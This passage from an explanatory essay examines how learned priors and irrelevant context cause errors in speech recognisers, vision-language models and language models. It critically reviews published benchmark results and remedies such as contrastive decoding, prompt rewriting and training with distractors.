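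The two results for Whisper large-v3 come from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) and from Aparin, Popov and colleagues' *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). They differ by a factor of two, so the choice of sounds and the test settings must matter a great deal. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, shows that newer recognisers have the same problem, though at lower rates. Given how much the test conditions matter, those lower rates don't prove that the newer recognisers are more reliable than Whisper.

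The invented text is often a repeated acknowledgement or a phrase typical of subtitles, which suggests that Whisper defaults to text that was common in its training transcripts. Each invented word can make the problem worse because it becomes part of the context for predicting the next one. If Whisper transcribes a silence as "thank you", "for watching" becomes more probable, although the recording contains no evidence for either phrase.

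Standard benchmarks can miss these errors. They usually report the word error rate, which compares a transcript with the words someone said, so they need recordings of speech. A recogniser could have an excellent word error rate and still invent text during every long pause.

### Subtracting the prior

Contrastive decoding tries to weaken the prior without retraining the model. It runs the model twice, once with the recording or image and once without it, and subtracts some of the second score from the first:

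new score = log p(w | x, h) − λ·log p(w | h)

Setting λ = 0 changes nothing, while λ = 1 cancels the prior and leaves only the evidence. In the "tea" and "key" example with noise, the original total favours "tea" by 3.0. Subtracting the whole prior of 5.3 gives −2.3, so the decoder correctly chooses "key". Any λ above about 0.57 is enough to make it choose "key".

The cost appears when the usual word is the right one. Suppose speakers say "tea" 200 times for every "key", and that the noisy sound favours the word they said by ten to one in 10 cases out of 11 and the other word by ten to one in the remaining case. The accuracies are:

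| Decoder | Ordinary speech | Only the unusual word |
|---|---|---|
| Full prior | 99.5% | 0% |
| Prior removed | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Removing the prior improves accuracy on unusual cases but increases errors in ordinary speech from about 0.5% to 9%. A test that contains only unusual cases shows the improvement but not the harm. A collection of altered images has the same limitation, so a method that improves accuracy on five-legged dogs should also be tested on normal ones.

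Subtraction can also favour absurd words. If the recording raises a word's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the word gets a high contrastive score even though it is still very improbable. A common safeguard is to consider only candidates whose original probability is at least, say, a tenth of the leading candidate's. But in our noisy example, "key" is only a twentieth as probable as "tea", so this safeguard would also block the correction.

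Another difficulty is finding the right prior to subtract. If a model recalls the usual number of legs only after recognising a parrot in the image, running it with the question alone won't reveal that expectation. Comparing its outputs for the image and a blurred copy could work better, if the parrot is still recognisable in the copy but the number of legs is not.

### Other ways to weaken the prior

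Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicted the class. Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy by 17.3 points on random backgrounds and by 22.3 points on consistently misleading ones. But it lowered accuracy on the original photographs, because the network relied less on the background, which is usually a helpful cue there.

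Training on counterexamples seems to have a narrower effect. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), researchers trained two small vision-language models to count legs on simple computer-drawn animals. The models' accuracy on Vo and colleagues' altered animals rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%, but the improvement did not generalise to other objects.

Adding examples to the prompt had mixed results. Vo and colleagues showed models one normal animal and one with an extra leg before asking about a new image. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 9.5% to 25.3%, but o4-mini's only from 0.2% to 1.8%. Stronger labels and a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs raised the two models' accuracy to 60.8% and 8.3%. The hint rules out the familiar answer, so it isn't available in ordinary use. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) suggests why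 examples can help. In its experiments, they made the models attend less to the parts of an image that trigger an expectation and more to the parts that contain the answer.

Reducing language priors across all tasks could also harm other abilities. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) cites work by Han and colleagues, who found that these priors help with high-level reasoning even though they often mislead models on perceptual tasks.

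Speech recognition has an advantage here, because a system can judge whether anyone is speaking separately from which word they said. It can then suppress the language prior in silence and keep it for noisy speech, where it may repair words. Aparin and colleagues adjusted Whisper's internal activity along features associated with invented text. For Whisper large-v3, this reduced the rate of invented text on clips without speech from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small increase in word errors on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% with no loss of accuracy on speech.

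A simpler remedy is to delete phrases that the recogniser often hallucinates. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* compiles a list of them for this purpose. This filter requires no change to the recogniser, but it can't distinguish a hallucinated "thank you" from one that was spoken unless it also checks the recording.

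## Irrelevant text in language-model prompts

Prompts to a language model often contain text that is irrelevant to the answer, such as earlier conversation, retrieved documents or extra details in a question. This text can be clear and true, so the difficulty is recognising that it doesn't matter.

### How irrelevant words compete for attention

Language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). In each layer, attention updates a token's state with a weighted average of information from that token and the ones before it. The weights come from a softmax over matches between queries and keys, as in BRIMs, but here every earlier token is a source. Suppose the score of one relevant token is higher by g than the score of each of n distractor tokens. The relevant token's weight is then

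1 / (1 + n·e^(−g))

| Distractor tokens | Weight on the relevant token, unrelated distractors (g = 6) | Weight on the relevant token, related distractors (g = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 88.1% |
| 10 | 97.6% | 42.5% |
| 100 | 80.1% | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 28.7% | 0.7% |

Related words match the query better, so ten of them take away more weight than 100 unrelated ones. A real model computes many such averages in every layer, and training can widen the gap in scores, so we can't use the table to predict how much accuracy would fall.

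Within a single forward pass, a transformer has no feedback connections from higher layers to lower ones. An instruction can still act as a task cue because the tokens after it can attend to it, starting in the lowest layers. An instruction at the start of a prompt can therefore affect how the model processes everything that follows. A question at the end can affect only what the model takes from the earlier text, not how it processes that text.

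Each word a language model writes becomes part of its next input, so information from the top layer returns to the bottom layer between passes. Written reasoning can therefore carry a top-down signal, which may steer the model away from a distractor or repeatedly back to it.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) measured attention in a small Qwen3 model as it answered simple questions that came with irrelevant numbers. The model attended to the irrelevant numbers much more when its answer was wrong. This doesn't prove that attention caused the errors, since a model that has already started calculating with those numbers will also attend to them.

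Related text can sometimes help. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), irrelevant or random text slightly lowered the score of the right answer in all but one of the models. But adding a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia helped Llama-3.1-8B complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of". Without that sentence, its top answers included "love" and "football", and with it they shifted towards "Spanish".

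### One added sentence

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems in an early controlled test, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence compares Jessica's age 20 years ago with that of Claire's father.

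The main model was OpenAI's code-davinci-002. When the prompt included an example solved step by step, adding irrelevant text lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 72.4%. With three other ways of prompting, accuracy fell by 15 to 29 percentage points. Irrelevant sentences on the same topic as the problem lowered accuracy more (to 63.1%) than off-topic ones (to 80.7%).

Part of the fall in accuracy may come from how the researchers chose the problems. They kept 100 that at least one of the prompting methods had solved, whereas accuracy on a wider set was only about 60%. The model may have solved some of the 100 by luck, so even a harmless change of wording could have lowered its score. Researchers could measure this effect by adding a neutral sentence that nobody could mistake for part of the problem.

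Shi and colleagues also report that the model solved every version of only 6 of the 100 problems. This count makes the model look less reliable than it is, because each problem had about 40 versions, each with a different added sentence. A model with an independent 90% chance on each version would solve all 40 only 1.5% of the time.

In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced GSM-NoOp, which adds a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) cites accuracy losses of up to 65% from this work. Both tests used models that are now several generations old.

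### More distractors

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents GSM-DC, a test that varies the number of distractors in arithmetic problems. The researchers generated the problems from diagrams of quantities that depend on one another. A program finds the path from the known quantities to the answer, then adds quantities off that path, so the researchers know exactly which sentences are irrelevant. They tested six models with 1 to 15 distractors, using 100 problems per condition.

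On problems that required five steps, Grok-3-Beta's accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. These scores count a solution as correct only if every equation the model writes is correct. Final-answer accuracy was higher and fell less. However, every result in these problems is an integer from 0 to 4, so a guess would be right about a fifth of the time.

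Yang and colleagues describe the error rate as growing with a power of the number of distractors, and report that the exponent for Grok-3-Beta rises from 0.11 to 0.49 as problems go from two steps to five. The larger exponent doesn't fit the accuracies above. Errors rose from 57% to 81% as distractors went from 1 to 15, which implies an exponent of about 0.13. With an exponent of 0.49, there would be almost four times as many errors with 15 distractors as with one.

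### Longer reasoning

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested whether models that reason at length before answering notice what is irrelevant. They gave nine models questions whose answer was always 2, such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange. Between the description and the question, they inserted one to five distractors, either statements about probabilities or pieces of computer code.

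The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled setup, they asked for different amounts of reasoning. In the natural setup, they sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length.

With the probability statements, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned briefly, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% when it reasoned longer. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% in the natural setup with five distractors. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and its accuracy with computer code rose when the researchers asked for more reasoning.

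The controlled setup is better evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, since in the natural setup a model may write more because it is already confused. That could explain R1's steep fall, which appeared only in the natural setup. Opus 4 declined in both. In their reasoning, the models tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, which would be sensible if all of it mattered.

Longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on Shi and colleagues' arithmetic problems, so the effect depends on the task. The effect can also involve a learned expectation. When Gema and colleagues gave models trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles, the models often tried to solve the famous version. Adding distractors to these questions tended to raise accuracy, especially for o3, apparently because they made the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

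### Distraction in 2026

Akimitsu tested 38 models, including Qwen3.7 Max, on 60 graduate-level economics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. The passage lowered average accuracy by 12.3 points, from 58.7% to about 46%. One model lost 27.3 points, and only Claude Sonnet 4 lost none. Mistakes by the AI grader are unlikely to explain the loss, because accuracy fell more on the answers that a fixed rule could grade.

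| Models | Number | Accuracy without the passage | Accuracy with it | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection against irrelevant text, because the differences in points lost are not statistically significant. But the models that reason by default lost a smaller share of their correct answers than the other models did. The groups also differ in ways other than reasoning, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. Testing the same models with reasoning on and off would be better.

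These results come from one subject and one author, predate the newest models, and include no human scores to show how distracting the passages are. Still, they are evidence that plausible irrelevant text remained a substantial problem for many models in mid-2026, at least on hard questions.

How much damage irrelevant text does depends on the text and the task. Lee and colleagues added three kinds to 11 existing tests, and four of the tests show the range of effects on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

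| Added text | Competition maths (AIME25) | Science (GPQA) | Questions across documents (MultihopRAG) | Social bias (BBQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 84.4 | 84.0 | 94.0 |
| Random document | 81.3 | 72.0 | 81.0 | 90.0 |
| Random conversation | 83.3 | 72.0 | 82.8 | 84.0 |
| Passage written to resemble the question's topic | 83.2 | 69.8 | 33.0 | 60.5 |

The last row uses passages that a language model wrote for each question. The researchers filtered out distractors that helped, but some of the rest may support a wrong answer rather than just being irrelevant. The random documents and conversations are therefore a cleaner test of irrelevance.

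The paper's most striking figure, a fall of about 80% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's average score, depends on using the harmonic mean of the 11 scores, which gives the lowest scores the most influence. The ordinary average falls by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

### An instruction to ignore irrelevant text

The simplest remedy is to tell the model what to do. Shi and colleagues put this sentence before the example in the prompt: "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." The accuracies of code-davinci-002 were:

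| Prompt | No distractor | One distractor | One distractor and the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example solved step by step | 95.0% | 72.4% | 77.8% |
| Example split into smaller questions | 94.0% | 77.5% | 80.6% |
| Example solved with a program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 56.7% |
| No example, only "Let's think step by step" | 44.0% | 29.0% | 30.5% |

The instruction recovered between 8% and 24% of the lost accuracy. It also helped on questions about football reports, which naturally contain irrelevant details, but only by 1.0 to 2.6 points. Taking the most common of 20 answers worked better. Combined with the step-by-step example, this method gave 88.1% accuracy with a distractor and 96.0% without one, but it took 20 times as much computation.

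An instruction to ignore irrelevant text could also make a model overlook something it needs. On ordinary arithmetic problems, the instruction changed accuracy by −1.5 to +1.3 points, and Shi and colleagues found no general loss. These changes don't show how often the model overlooked necessary facts, because other improvements could offset those errors. Changing the question would measure this directly. For example, if the question in the problem about Jessica were how old Claire's father is, the sentence about him would become necessary.

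Evidence from newer models is less encouraging, although the instructions tested were different. Lee and colleagues used a prompt designed to help models find and use relevant passages in a long text. The prompt changed Qwen3-30B-A3B's average score by less than 2% for every kind of distractor. In Akimitsu's experiment, asking for a complete explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not detectably reduce the drop in accuracy caused by the irrelevant passage.

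### Rewriting the prompt first

Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, proposed removing irrelevant text before the model answers. The model first rewrites the prompt, keeping only what is useful for the question, and then answers from the rewritten version alone. It has already read the question when it rewrites the prompt, so it can choose what to keep based on the question. The text it leaves out can't compete for attention in the second step.

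*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) reports that its method outperformed ordinary prompting on question answering, arithmetic problems and long-form writing when prompts contained opinions or irrelevant information. Success on all three tasks suggests that the method isn't limited to one kind of distractor.

Rewriting resembles gating with a gain of zero, so a mistake in the first step can lower accuracy. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems without a distractor and 70% with one. Each problem has five necessary sentences, and rewriting removes every distractor but keeps each necessary sentence 97% of the time. All five then remain in about 86% of problems. If the model always fails when one is missing, its accuracy is about 77%. That is better than 70% but worse than 90%, so rewriting every prompt improves overall accuracy only if more than about 64% of prompts contain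 a distractor.

The rewriting model also has to read the distractors, which could mislead it. Lee and colleagues found this problem in three related methods that revise instructions or keep organised notes for the model. The methods often removed only some of the irrelevant text, and they improved accuracy little. They also sometimes discarded necessary information, though the paper doesn't report how often. These methods differ from System 2 Attention, so their results don't rule out a benefit from rewriting each prompt.

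### Training with distractors

Yang and colleagues trained a small model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, on 30,000 generated problems with different numbers of distractors. The training problems required up to 15 steps, and the tests went up to 22. The table shows the percentage of solutions in which every step was correct:

| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | Over 15 steps, with distractors | Up to 15 steps, no distractors | Over 15 steps, no distractors |
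|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 13.2 | 82.0 | 17.1 |
| Few | 64.8 | 6.9 | 67.3 | 7.1 |
| Medium number | 65.8 | 7.2 | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Many | 78.0 | 18.6 | 82.3 | 19.9 |
| Mixture | 73.2 | 15.3 | 78.1 | 15.6 |

Training with many distractors more than doubled accuracy on problems of familiar length and did not reduce it on problems without distractors. Training with only a few distractors lowered accuracy on problems without distractors by almost 15 points. So a model can learn to ignore irrelevant text without losing accuracy overall, but whether it does depends on the training examples.

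The gain was much smaller on longer problems. Those problems also contained the same kind of distractor as the training set, so this experiment doesn't show whether the model would ignore other kinds, such as an irrelevant conversation.

Lee and colleagues trained three models on a wider range of distractors. These were the average scores on the 11 tests with passages written to resemble the question's topic:

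| Model | No extra training | Training on correct responses | Reward for the right answer | Reward for the answer and for finding useful text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Training on correct responses made both Qwen models worse, which the researchers attribute to the models losing abilities they already had. Training with rewards worked better, but the largest model gained less than 3 points. The most successful version gave an extra reward when the model quoted or paraphrased the useful part of the prompt. This discourages the model from discarding necessary text, although the paper doesn't report how often that happens.

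The training texts came from different sources than the test texts, so the improvement carried over to new passages. But both sets contained random documents, random conversations and passages written to resemble the question's topic, so the experiment did not test whether the improvement carries over to other kinds of distractor.
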